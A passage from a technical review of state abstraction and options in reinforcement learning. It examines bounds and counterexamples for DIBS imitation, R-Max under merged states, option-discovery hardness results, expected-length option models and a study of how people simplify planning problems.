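A simple example contradicts that lemma. In one state, the expert always earns a reward of 1 and stays there, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. A copy makes the same choice 99% of the time and otherwise falls into a trap with no reward. DIBS can produce such a copy by averaging the expert's actions over a group of states, if 1% of the visits to the group are to states where the expert acts differently. The copy's value is about 50, a loss of about 50. Its KL divergence from the expert is only 0.0145 bits, so the lemma limits the loss to 17 (or 14 if the divergence is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms). The proof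 includes the reward lost to a mistake at the current step but omits the loss carried into the next state. An extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) would make the inequality hold in this example, but it would raise the limit to 1,700, far above the largest possible loss of 100.

The theorem has two further faults. Its proof yields the square root of the KL divergence, but its statement uses the divergence itself, which is much smaller when the policies are close. It also bounds the number of groups by a multiple of their entropy, which is zero for a single group, so the bound is zero even though there is one group. DIBS is still a reasonable way to imitate an expert with few groups, and the Four Rooms results support that use, but the theorem does not guarantee how much value the imitation keeps.

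### Larger problems and weaker demonstrators

In the Atari game Breakout, Abel trained a neural network to compress four consecutive screens into 25 numbers and use them to imitate the expert's actions. Higher values of β improved play and preserved details such as the paddle's position, but the agent still scored below the expert.

Other experiments relied less on an expert. When the agent's own policy determined which states it visited, DIBS converged in every Four Rooms run, and for β above 2 the result was about as good as the expert. No proof guarantees this convergence. In another experiment, Abel placed the goal in each of the four corners in turn and merged only states that DIBS had grouped together in all four tasks. This rule avoids the chains that caused problems for the 90% test, but at β = 20 it left only a few small groups.

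Chapter 5 summarizes work led by Kavosh Asadi on continuous states. A neural network gives each state a probability of belonging to each of several discrete groups, and is trained to make the actions in demonstrated trajectories as likely as possible. Theorem 5.3 bounds the average difference between the resulting action probabilities and the optimal ones, but not the loss in value. The bound depends on the training error, the network's flexibility and the amount of data, and it assumes future states come from the same distribution as the training states.

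In Puddle World, a navigation task, Q-learning with these groups reliably reached the goal by about episode 30, both in the training task and in related tasks it had not seen. It also learned to land a simulated spacecraft, but needed more experience in the unseen tasks. Q-learning with a linear function of the raw features made no progress on either problem, though it matched Q-learning with the learned groups at balancing a pole.

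### Limiting information without an expert

An agent on its own has no expert to define what is relevant. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) lets the agent choose its own learning target. The designer sets one number that trades off how much information the agent must acquire against how good its policy should be, and the agent computes what is worth learning. The paper also bounds the agent's expected regret, which is the reward it loses compared with optimal behaviour.

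*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reviews this line of work. The agents it describes limit the information that passes from their beliefs about the environment to their choice of action, with a penalty of λ for each unit, whereas DIBS limits the information that a group carries about the current state. The agents' algorithm, BLASTS, draws many possible environments from the agent's beliefs and uses Blahut–Arimoto to find action probabilities for each one. It then picks one environment at random and uses its probabilities to choose an action.

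In a test with three actions whose believed average rewards were centred on −1, 0 and 1, BLASTS explored widely when λ, the penalty on using information, was below 0.1. At moderate values of λ, it dropped the worst action, then the middle one, and finally took only the best. Above a λ of about 10, it drifted towards choosing at random. Arumugam and colleagues explain this last stage by saying that the penalty had become too high for the algorithm to use information. But under their objective, always taking the action with the best average also uses no information about which environment is the true one, and it earns 1 on average, whereas random choice earns 0. Random choice is therefore not optimal at any λ. It probably arises because the algorithm starts from equal probabilities and stops before it converges.

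The information limit also doesn't reduce the computation needed to choose an action. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws one possible environment and takes the best action in it, while BLASTS draws many and runs an iterative optimization before each action.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compresses states and actions together and lets the level of detail change during learning. His measure of distortion compares rewards and transitions, so it needs no demonstrator. He proves that the error in the estimated optimal values is at most

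(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures how badly the abstract problem matches the original. While the learning error is larger, a finer abstraction would help little, so the agent keeps learning with the current one. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, the agent raises β and continues with a finer abstraction.

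Rosas measured how much detail remained when the policy first became optimal, expressed as an effective share of the original state-action pairs. The table compares this share with that of an exact homomorphism, which merges only pairs that match perfectly. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
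| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

Most of the compression in Four Rooms came from states, and most of it in Taxi came from actions. Both problems are small enough to list every state. The method needs a distance between state-action pairs before it can compress them, and Four Rooms alone has about 1.4 million pairs of state-action pairs. The refinement rule also uses an average distortion, while the theorem concerns the worst state.

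### Choosing options that shorten planning

Chapter 6 turns to actions and follows Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*. The planner knows the whole MDP and wants to add options so that value iteration finishes in fewer sweeps. To keep the count of options meaningful, the analysis uses point options, each of which starts in one state and ends in one state. It poses two problems:

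- MinOptionMaxIter (MOMI): find the fewest options with which value iteration converges within ℓ sweeps.
- MinIterMaxOption (MIMO): given a limit of k options, find those that minimize the number of sweeps.

Value iteration takes 29 sweeps in the hallway when each row is merged into a single state. To finish within ten, the planner needs two options, one from row 10 to the exit and one from row 19. Each gives its starting row the correct value in the first sweep, and the nine rows behind it then get theirs, one row per sweep. Without the merging, every column needs its own pair of options, for a total of 20, because a sideways step to another column's option would waste a move.

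Both problems are NP-hard in general, even when actions are deterministic, although the answer is easy to see in a hallway. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. Jinnai and colleagues build an MDP in which each element is a state three steps from the goal, and the first step leads to a state representing a set that contains it. With an option from a set to the goal, the values of all the elements in that set can be computed in two sweeps. Finding k options that let planning finish in two sweeps is therefore equivalent to finding k sets that contain every element.

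MOMI is also hard to approximate. For deterministic MDPs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor better than the order of log n, where n is the size of the input, unless P = NP. When outcomes are random, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor more than slightly below n, under a somewhat stronger assumption. Returning every candidate option achieves a factor of n.

Their algorithm for MOMI, A-MOMI, works as follows:

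1. Solve the MDP and calculate how many sweeps each state would need if an option led from some other state to the goal.
2. For each possible starting state, list the states that such an option would bring within the deadline.
3. Choose starting states whose lists together cover every state that would otherwise miss the deadline, using a standard approximation algorithm for set cover.
4. Add an option from each chosen state to the goal.

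The options always meet the deadline. In a deterministic MDP, their number is within a factor of order log n of the minimum, which matches the hardness result. The analysis assumes that every optimal policy eventually reaches a single goal state and that the agent cannot collect positive rewards in a loop along the way.

For MIMO, the analogous algorithm chooses k starting states so that no state is too many sweeps away from the nearest of them. Adding options one at a time can miss the best set. In a six-state example from the paper, the best single option reduces planning from four sweeps to three, and the best pair reduces it to two. But adding any second option to the best single one still leaves planning at three sweeps.

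In Four Rooms and an open 9-by-9 grid, the approximate options were nearly as good as the optimal ones. Exhaustive search could handle at most four options in ten minutes. The common rule of thumb of starting options at bottlenecks, such as doorways, also came close to optimal in Four Rooms.

A-MOMI cannot speed up the problem it is given, because its first step already solves that problem. In the merged hallway, ordinary value iteration evaluates 120 state-action pairs in each of 29 sweeps, or 3,480 in total. With the two options, it evaluates only 1,220, but finding where to place them requires the original 3,480 evaluations first. Jinnai and colleagues therefore recommend using their algorithms as a benchmark for faster heuristics. Reusing the options on new tasks could make up for the extra computation, but an option that leads to one goal may be useless when the goal moves, and choosing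 the best options for a distribution of tasks is also NP-hard.

Later work has used other known optimization problems to address this one. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes a reduction by Ivanov and colleagues to k-medians with penalties, which involves placing k centres to keep total distances small, with the option of leaving some points unserved for a penalty.

The sweep count doesn't include the extra choices that options add to each sweep. Each point option adds only one evaluation, but options that can start anywhere add substantial computation. With four original actions, adding four such options doubles the computation per sweep, so they reduce the total only if they more than halve the number of sweeps. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, account for this by multiplying the operations per sweep by the number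 of sweeps. Their objective therefore favours options that are available in only a few states.

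## Testing whether an abstraction speeds up learning and planning

An abstraction that is easy to build and preserves a good policy can still fail requirement D2, which is that the agent learn or plan faster with it. Chapter 4 of the thesis gives a case where grouping two states stops a reliable learner from learning at all.

### A grouping that defeats R-Max

R-Max is a PAC-MDP algorithm that builds a model of its environment by counting outcomes. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than m times in a state earns the maximum reward, so it seeks out those actions. After m tries, it replaces this assumption with what it observed.

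For Theorem 4.6, Abel places three states, s0, s1 and s2, in a row. The agent can go left, go right, or loop, which keeps it in place. Looping earns 0.001 in s0 and s1, and 1 in s2. With γ = 0.95, the best plan from s0 is to go right twice and then loop.

Now merge s0 and s1. "Right" is the best action in both, so the grouping can still express the optimal policy and its value loss is zero. R-Max sees a single abstract state, and while all three actions there are still unknown, it tries them in turn:

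1. Left from s0 leaves the agent in s0.
2. Right takes it to s1.
3. Loop keeps it in s1.
4. Left returns it to s0, and the cycle continues.

The agent only goes right from s0, so it never reaches s2. After m rounds, its model assigns zero probability to leaving the merged state. The agent then loops forever because looping has the highest reward it has seen. Looping is worth about 0.02, while going right from s0 is worth about 0.90 by the values in the proof.

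A planner could use the same grouping successfully. If s0 and s1 have equal weights in the abstract MDP, going right reaches s2 half the time and is worth about 0.90, so the planner goes right. The failure also depends on how R-Max breaks ties, because an agent that chose randomly among unknown actions would sometimes go right twice in a row and discover s2. The theorem therefore shows that grouping can break the PAC-MDP guarantee, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

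The proof uses a tolerance ε of 0.1 for merging states, but the text gives 0.01 for the accompanying experiment. With the values in the proof, going right is worth 0.05 more in s1 than in s0, so a tolerance of 0.01 would not merge them. Either 0.01 is a misprint or the experiment used a different chain. R-Max with the merged states was still far from a good policy after the experiment's 250 steps. Abel leaves open whether Delayed Q-learning, a PAC-MDP algorithm that learns values without a model, keeps its guarantee when states are merged.

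Corollary 4.1 gives the general reason for the mismatch between planning and learning. The weights in an abstract MDP are fixed, but when an agent learns by acting, the weights depend on how often it visits each ground state, so they shift as its policy changes. In the equal-weights model of the chain, an agent that keeps going right has a 50% chance of reaching s2 after one step and a 75% chance after two. In the real chain, the chances are 0% and 100%.

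### Restoring the guarantee

Proofs that a learned model becomes accurate often assume independent samples. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption can fail when the agent sees only groups of states. Starre's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Lost in abstraction* (2025), gives the full argument.

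In Starre's example, group A contains states 1 and 2. From state 1, the agent moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2, these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. If the agent starts in state 1, its first exit from A goes to B with probability 0.6, and its second with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the exits were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 (the thesis misprints this as 0.321). The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first exit to B returns the agent to state 1, from which it again moves to B with probability 0.6.

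The solution is to compare each outcome with its expected value in the ground state the agent was actually in. The difference averages zero whatever happened before, so the differences form what probability theory calls a martingale difference sequence. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the sum of such a sequence can drift, even without independence. Suppose the agent has tried an action N times in one of K groups. The probability that its estimated transitions differ by more than ε in total from the true average, weighted by its own visits, is at most

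2^K e^(−Nε²/8).

The corresponding bound for independent samples has 2 in place of 8, so learning from dependent samples takes about four times as many. Grouping cells can more than offset this increase. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the hallway's 30 rows require about 19,000 samples of each action per row, or 2.3 million in total. Treating the 300 cells separately, with independent samples, requires about 42,000 samples of each action per cell, or 51 million in total.

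Starre and colleagues use this result to give R-Max a new guarantee when merged states have similar rewards and similar probabilities of reaching each group. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of groups, not the number of ground states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the price is an extra loss in average reward per step of up to

3η_R + 1.5(T − 1)Kη_T,

where η_R and η_T are the largest differences in rewards and transition probabilities within a group, and T is roughly how many steps the optimal policy needs to approach its long-run average reward. With 30 groups, T = 100, identical rewards and η_T = 0.0001, the loss could be as large as 0.45 per step. At η_T = 0.001, the bound exceeds the maximum reward.

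This does not contradict Theorem 4.6. In Abel's chain, going right from s0 never leads to s2 and going right from s1 always does, so η_T is 1. R-Max's model of the chain is accurate for the states in which it tried each action, but those states do not represent the whole group. The new guarantee also requires every policy to keep revisiting every state, but an agent in the chain can loop in one place forever. Starre claims that the guarantee extends to groupings by similar Q*, the kind used in the chain, but gives only a proof sketch.

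More recent work removes the need for constant revisiting by restarting the agent after every H steps. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, studied optimistic learners, which, like R-Max, overestimate what they have not explored. They bound the total regret by two terms. One is an abstraction cost paid in every episode, of the order of

Hη_R + H²η_P / 2,

where η_P is the largest total difference in transition probabilities between merged states. The other is a learning cost that grows with the square root of the number of groups. Merging 300 cells into 30 rows cuts the learning cost by a factor of about 3.2, and merging the rows adds no abstraction cost because the cells in each row behave identically. For imperfect groupings, Kandemir and Çelikok prove that no agent can avoid the abstraction cost in the worst case.

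They also examine agents that choose their own grouping. If an agent scores each grouping by how well the grouping predicts its own labels, a coarse grouping can score perfectly even when it merges states that require different actions. The agent then never collects data that would reveal the mistake. R-Max had a similar problem in the chain, since its model correctly predicted that it would stay in the merged state.

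Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), drops the Markov assumption. The environment may depend on the agent's entire history, and an abstraction maps histories to states. One chapter covers the convergence of Q-learning when all histories that map to the same state have the same optimal action values. According to Starre's summary of the earlier paper by Majeed and Marcus Hutter, Q-learning then converges to the optimal solution even though the states do not form an MDP. The result requires these values to be exactly equal, so it doesn't cover s0 and s1, and it doesn't show how fast Q-learning converges.

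### Experiments across many tasks

Abel tested groupings for lifelong learning, in which the agent merges states that were interchangeable in at least 90% of earlier tasks. Each agent faced a series of tasks with different goals, and Abel averaged the results over 100 tasks. In the first two problems below, agents had 100 episodes per task.

Colored Four Rooms is an 11-by-11 grid with a goal in the far corner of one of three rooms. An extra action repaints the whole grid in one of four colours at random, which quadruples the number of states without affecting the task. All the learned groupings helped Q-learning find good policies sooner and earn more reward, although its final policies were about as good without them. Delayed Q-learning learned faster and reached a better final policy with the grouping that sorts Q* values into buckets. The gains were even larger in Upworld, a 30-by-11 grid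 with a goal in one of 30 positions along the top row.

The benefit disappeared without the colours. In a plain 15-by-15 version of Four Rooms, the learned groupings reduced about 200 states to about 150, and Delayed Q-learning performed about as well as it did without them. A hand-made grouping with one abstract state per room made performance much worse, because the agent had to choose actions in the same way everywhere in a room and so could not walk along a wall and then turn through a doorway. The φ-relative options of chapter 9 avoid this problem.

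The gains do not account for the tasks an agent must solve to learn the groups. The sample bound that Abel used requires about 300 solved tasks, three times as many as the test covered. Colored Four Rooms has only three possible goals and Upworld only 30, so an agent that had solved 300 tasks would almost certainly have seen every goal already. The experiments show that removing irrelevant detail speeds up learning, but they provide little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

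Value iteration showed a similar pattern. Grouping reduced planning time greatly in Upworld and Colored Four Rooms, and by less in plain Four Rooms and the Random problem. In all four problems, the resulting policy had the same value with and without grouping.

Grouping can also improve plans without extra planning time. In *Abstraction for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, Starre, Katt and colleagues (2025) studied agents that see only part of the state and plan by simulating possible futures. Abstraction improved the agents' performance even with a fixed number of simulations. According to Starre, an abstract model can pool experience that a detailed model keeps separate, so each simulation uses better estimates. In some cases, this benefit outweighed the loss of information.

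### A simpler model of options

Before an agent can plan with an option, it has to predict where the option will end and how much to discount what comes next. The standard multi-time model records, for each possible end state s′,

Σ_t γ^t Pr(the option stops in s′ after t steps).

Chapter 7 of Abel's thesis proposes the expected-length model, which replaces the distribution of durations with its average μ:

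γ^μ Pr(the option stops in s′).

Suppose an option always ends in the same state and lasts either 1 or 9 steps with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the exact discount factor is (0.9 + 0.9^9) / 2, or 0.644. The average duration is 5 steps, so the simpler model gives 0.9^5, or 0.590. When there is only one end state, the simpler model never overestimates the discount factor, because finishing a given number of steps early raises it more than finishing that many steps late lowers it.

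This bias can change which option an agent chooses. With a discount factor of 0.9, an option that is equally likely to last 1 or 11 steps has an exact discount of 0.607, better than the 0.590 of an option that always lasts 5. The expected-length model gives the first option 0.531, so an agent using it picks the second and loses about 3% of the value. The error can be larger when the duration depends on where the option ends. Suppose an option is equally likely to reach one door in 1 step or another in 9, and only one door leads to a reward of 1. The expected-length model values the option at about 0.30 in either case, but its true value is 0.45 if the reward is behind the nearer door and 0.19 if it is behind the farther one.

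Abel argues for the simpler model on the grounds that an average is easier to learn than a full distribution over durations and end states. He also bounds how far the two models' values can differ in problems where the agent must reach a goal. In experiments in grid worlds, Taxi and a simulated playroom, agents generally learned as well with the simpler model as with the exact one, and sometimes faster, especially when options were arranged in a hierarchy. When γ is fixed, however, the agent can also learn the exact model without the full distribution, by recording γ^t each time the option ends and averaging the results for each end state.

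### Options that reach distant states

When rewards are rare, an agent may explore for a long time before it finds one to learn from. Chapter 8 measures this difficulty by cover time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. Covering options reduce cover time by linking states that are far apart.

The method treats states as points in a graph and possible moves as links. The graph's Laplacian matrix has each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two states are linked. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The second smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, is low when the graph is long and thin or has a bottleneck, and a higher value gives a lower upper bound on cover time. The corresponding eigenvector, the Fiedler vector, assigns a number to each state. Neighbours tend to have similar numbers, and states at opposite ends of the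 graph have very different ones. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the Fiedler vector.
2. Create options that lead between the states with the highest and lowest numbers.
3. Add the new link to the graph.

In the hallway with its rows merged, the Fiedler vector changes steadily from one end to the other, so the first options connect rows 1 and 30. Adding them raises the algebraic connectivity from 0.011 to 0.044. An agent that steps forward or back at random takes 841 steps on average to get from row 1 to row 30. If the agent is equally likely to use the option or step forward when it is in row 1, the average falls to 56, counting each step within the option.

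However, the agent must know how to reach row 30 before it can have this option, so the option is most useful when the reward later moves. An online version of the method builds the graph from the states visited so far and adds options as exploration continues.

Eigenoptions, an earlier method by Marlos Machado and colleagues, use several eigenvectors of the original graph. Each option moves the agent towards states where one eigenvector peaks. Covering options use only the Fiedler vector, but the algorithm recomputes it after adding each option, so each new option depends on the earlier ones. In Four Rooms and an open 9-by-9 grid, covering options produced higher connectivity and shorter cover times than eigenoptions. They also helped Q-learning in several problems with sparse rewards. The theory covers only random exploration, which is closest to how a learner behaves before it finds its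 first reward.

### How people simplify a planning problem

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), published in Nature, Mark Ho, Abel and colleagues tested whether people also plan with simplified models. Participants moved a marker through grid mazes with several obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The researchers compared these ratings with a model of an ideal planner that can leave obstacles out of its mental map. The planner finds a route as if the missing obstacles did not exist. The model scores that route in the real maze, then subtracts a penalty for each obstacle on the map. An obstacle is worth including only if knowing about it improves the route enough to make up for the penalty. This is similar to the trade-off between value loss and model size in Abel's thesis, although leaving out an obstacle changes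 the predicted effects of moves rather than merging states.

Participants were more aware of the obstacles that the model included. The pattern also held when the obstacles disappeared once participants began to move, which forced them to plan in advance. Other experiments relied less on awareness ratings and tested how well people remembered the obstacles, or hid the obstacles until participants moved the mouse over them. The model's predictions still helped explain the results after the researchers accounted for alternatives, such as how close an obstacle was to the route.

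These findings suggest that people with limited attention choose what to represent before or while they plan, instead of searching a complete map with shortcuts. They do not explain how people find a good simplification with little effort. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible simplified maps. An exhaustive search for the best one would require planning a route for each, far more work than planning once with every obstacle included.
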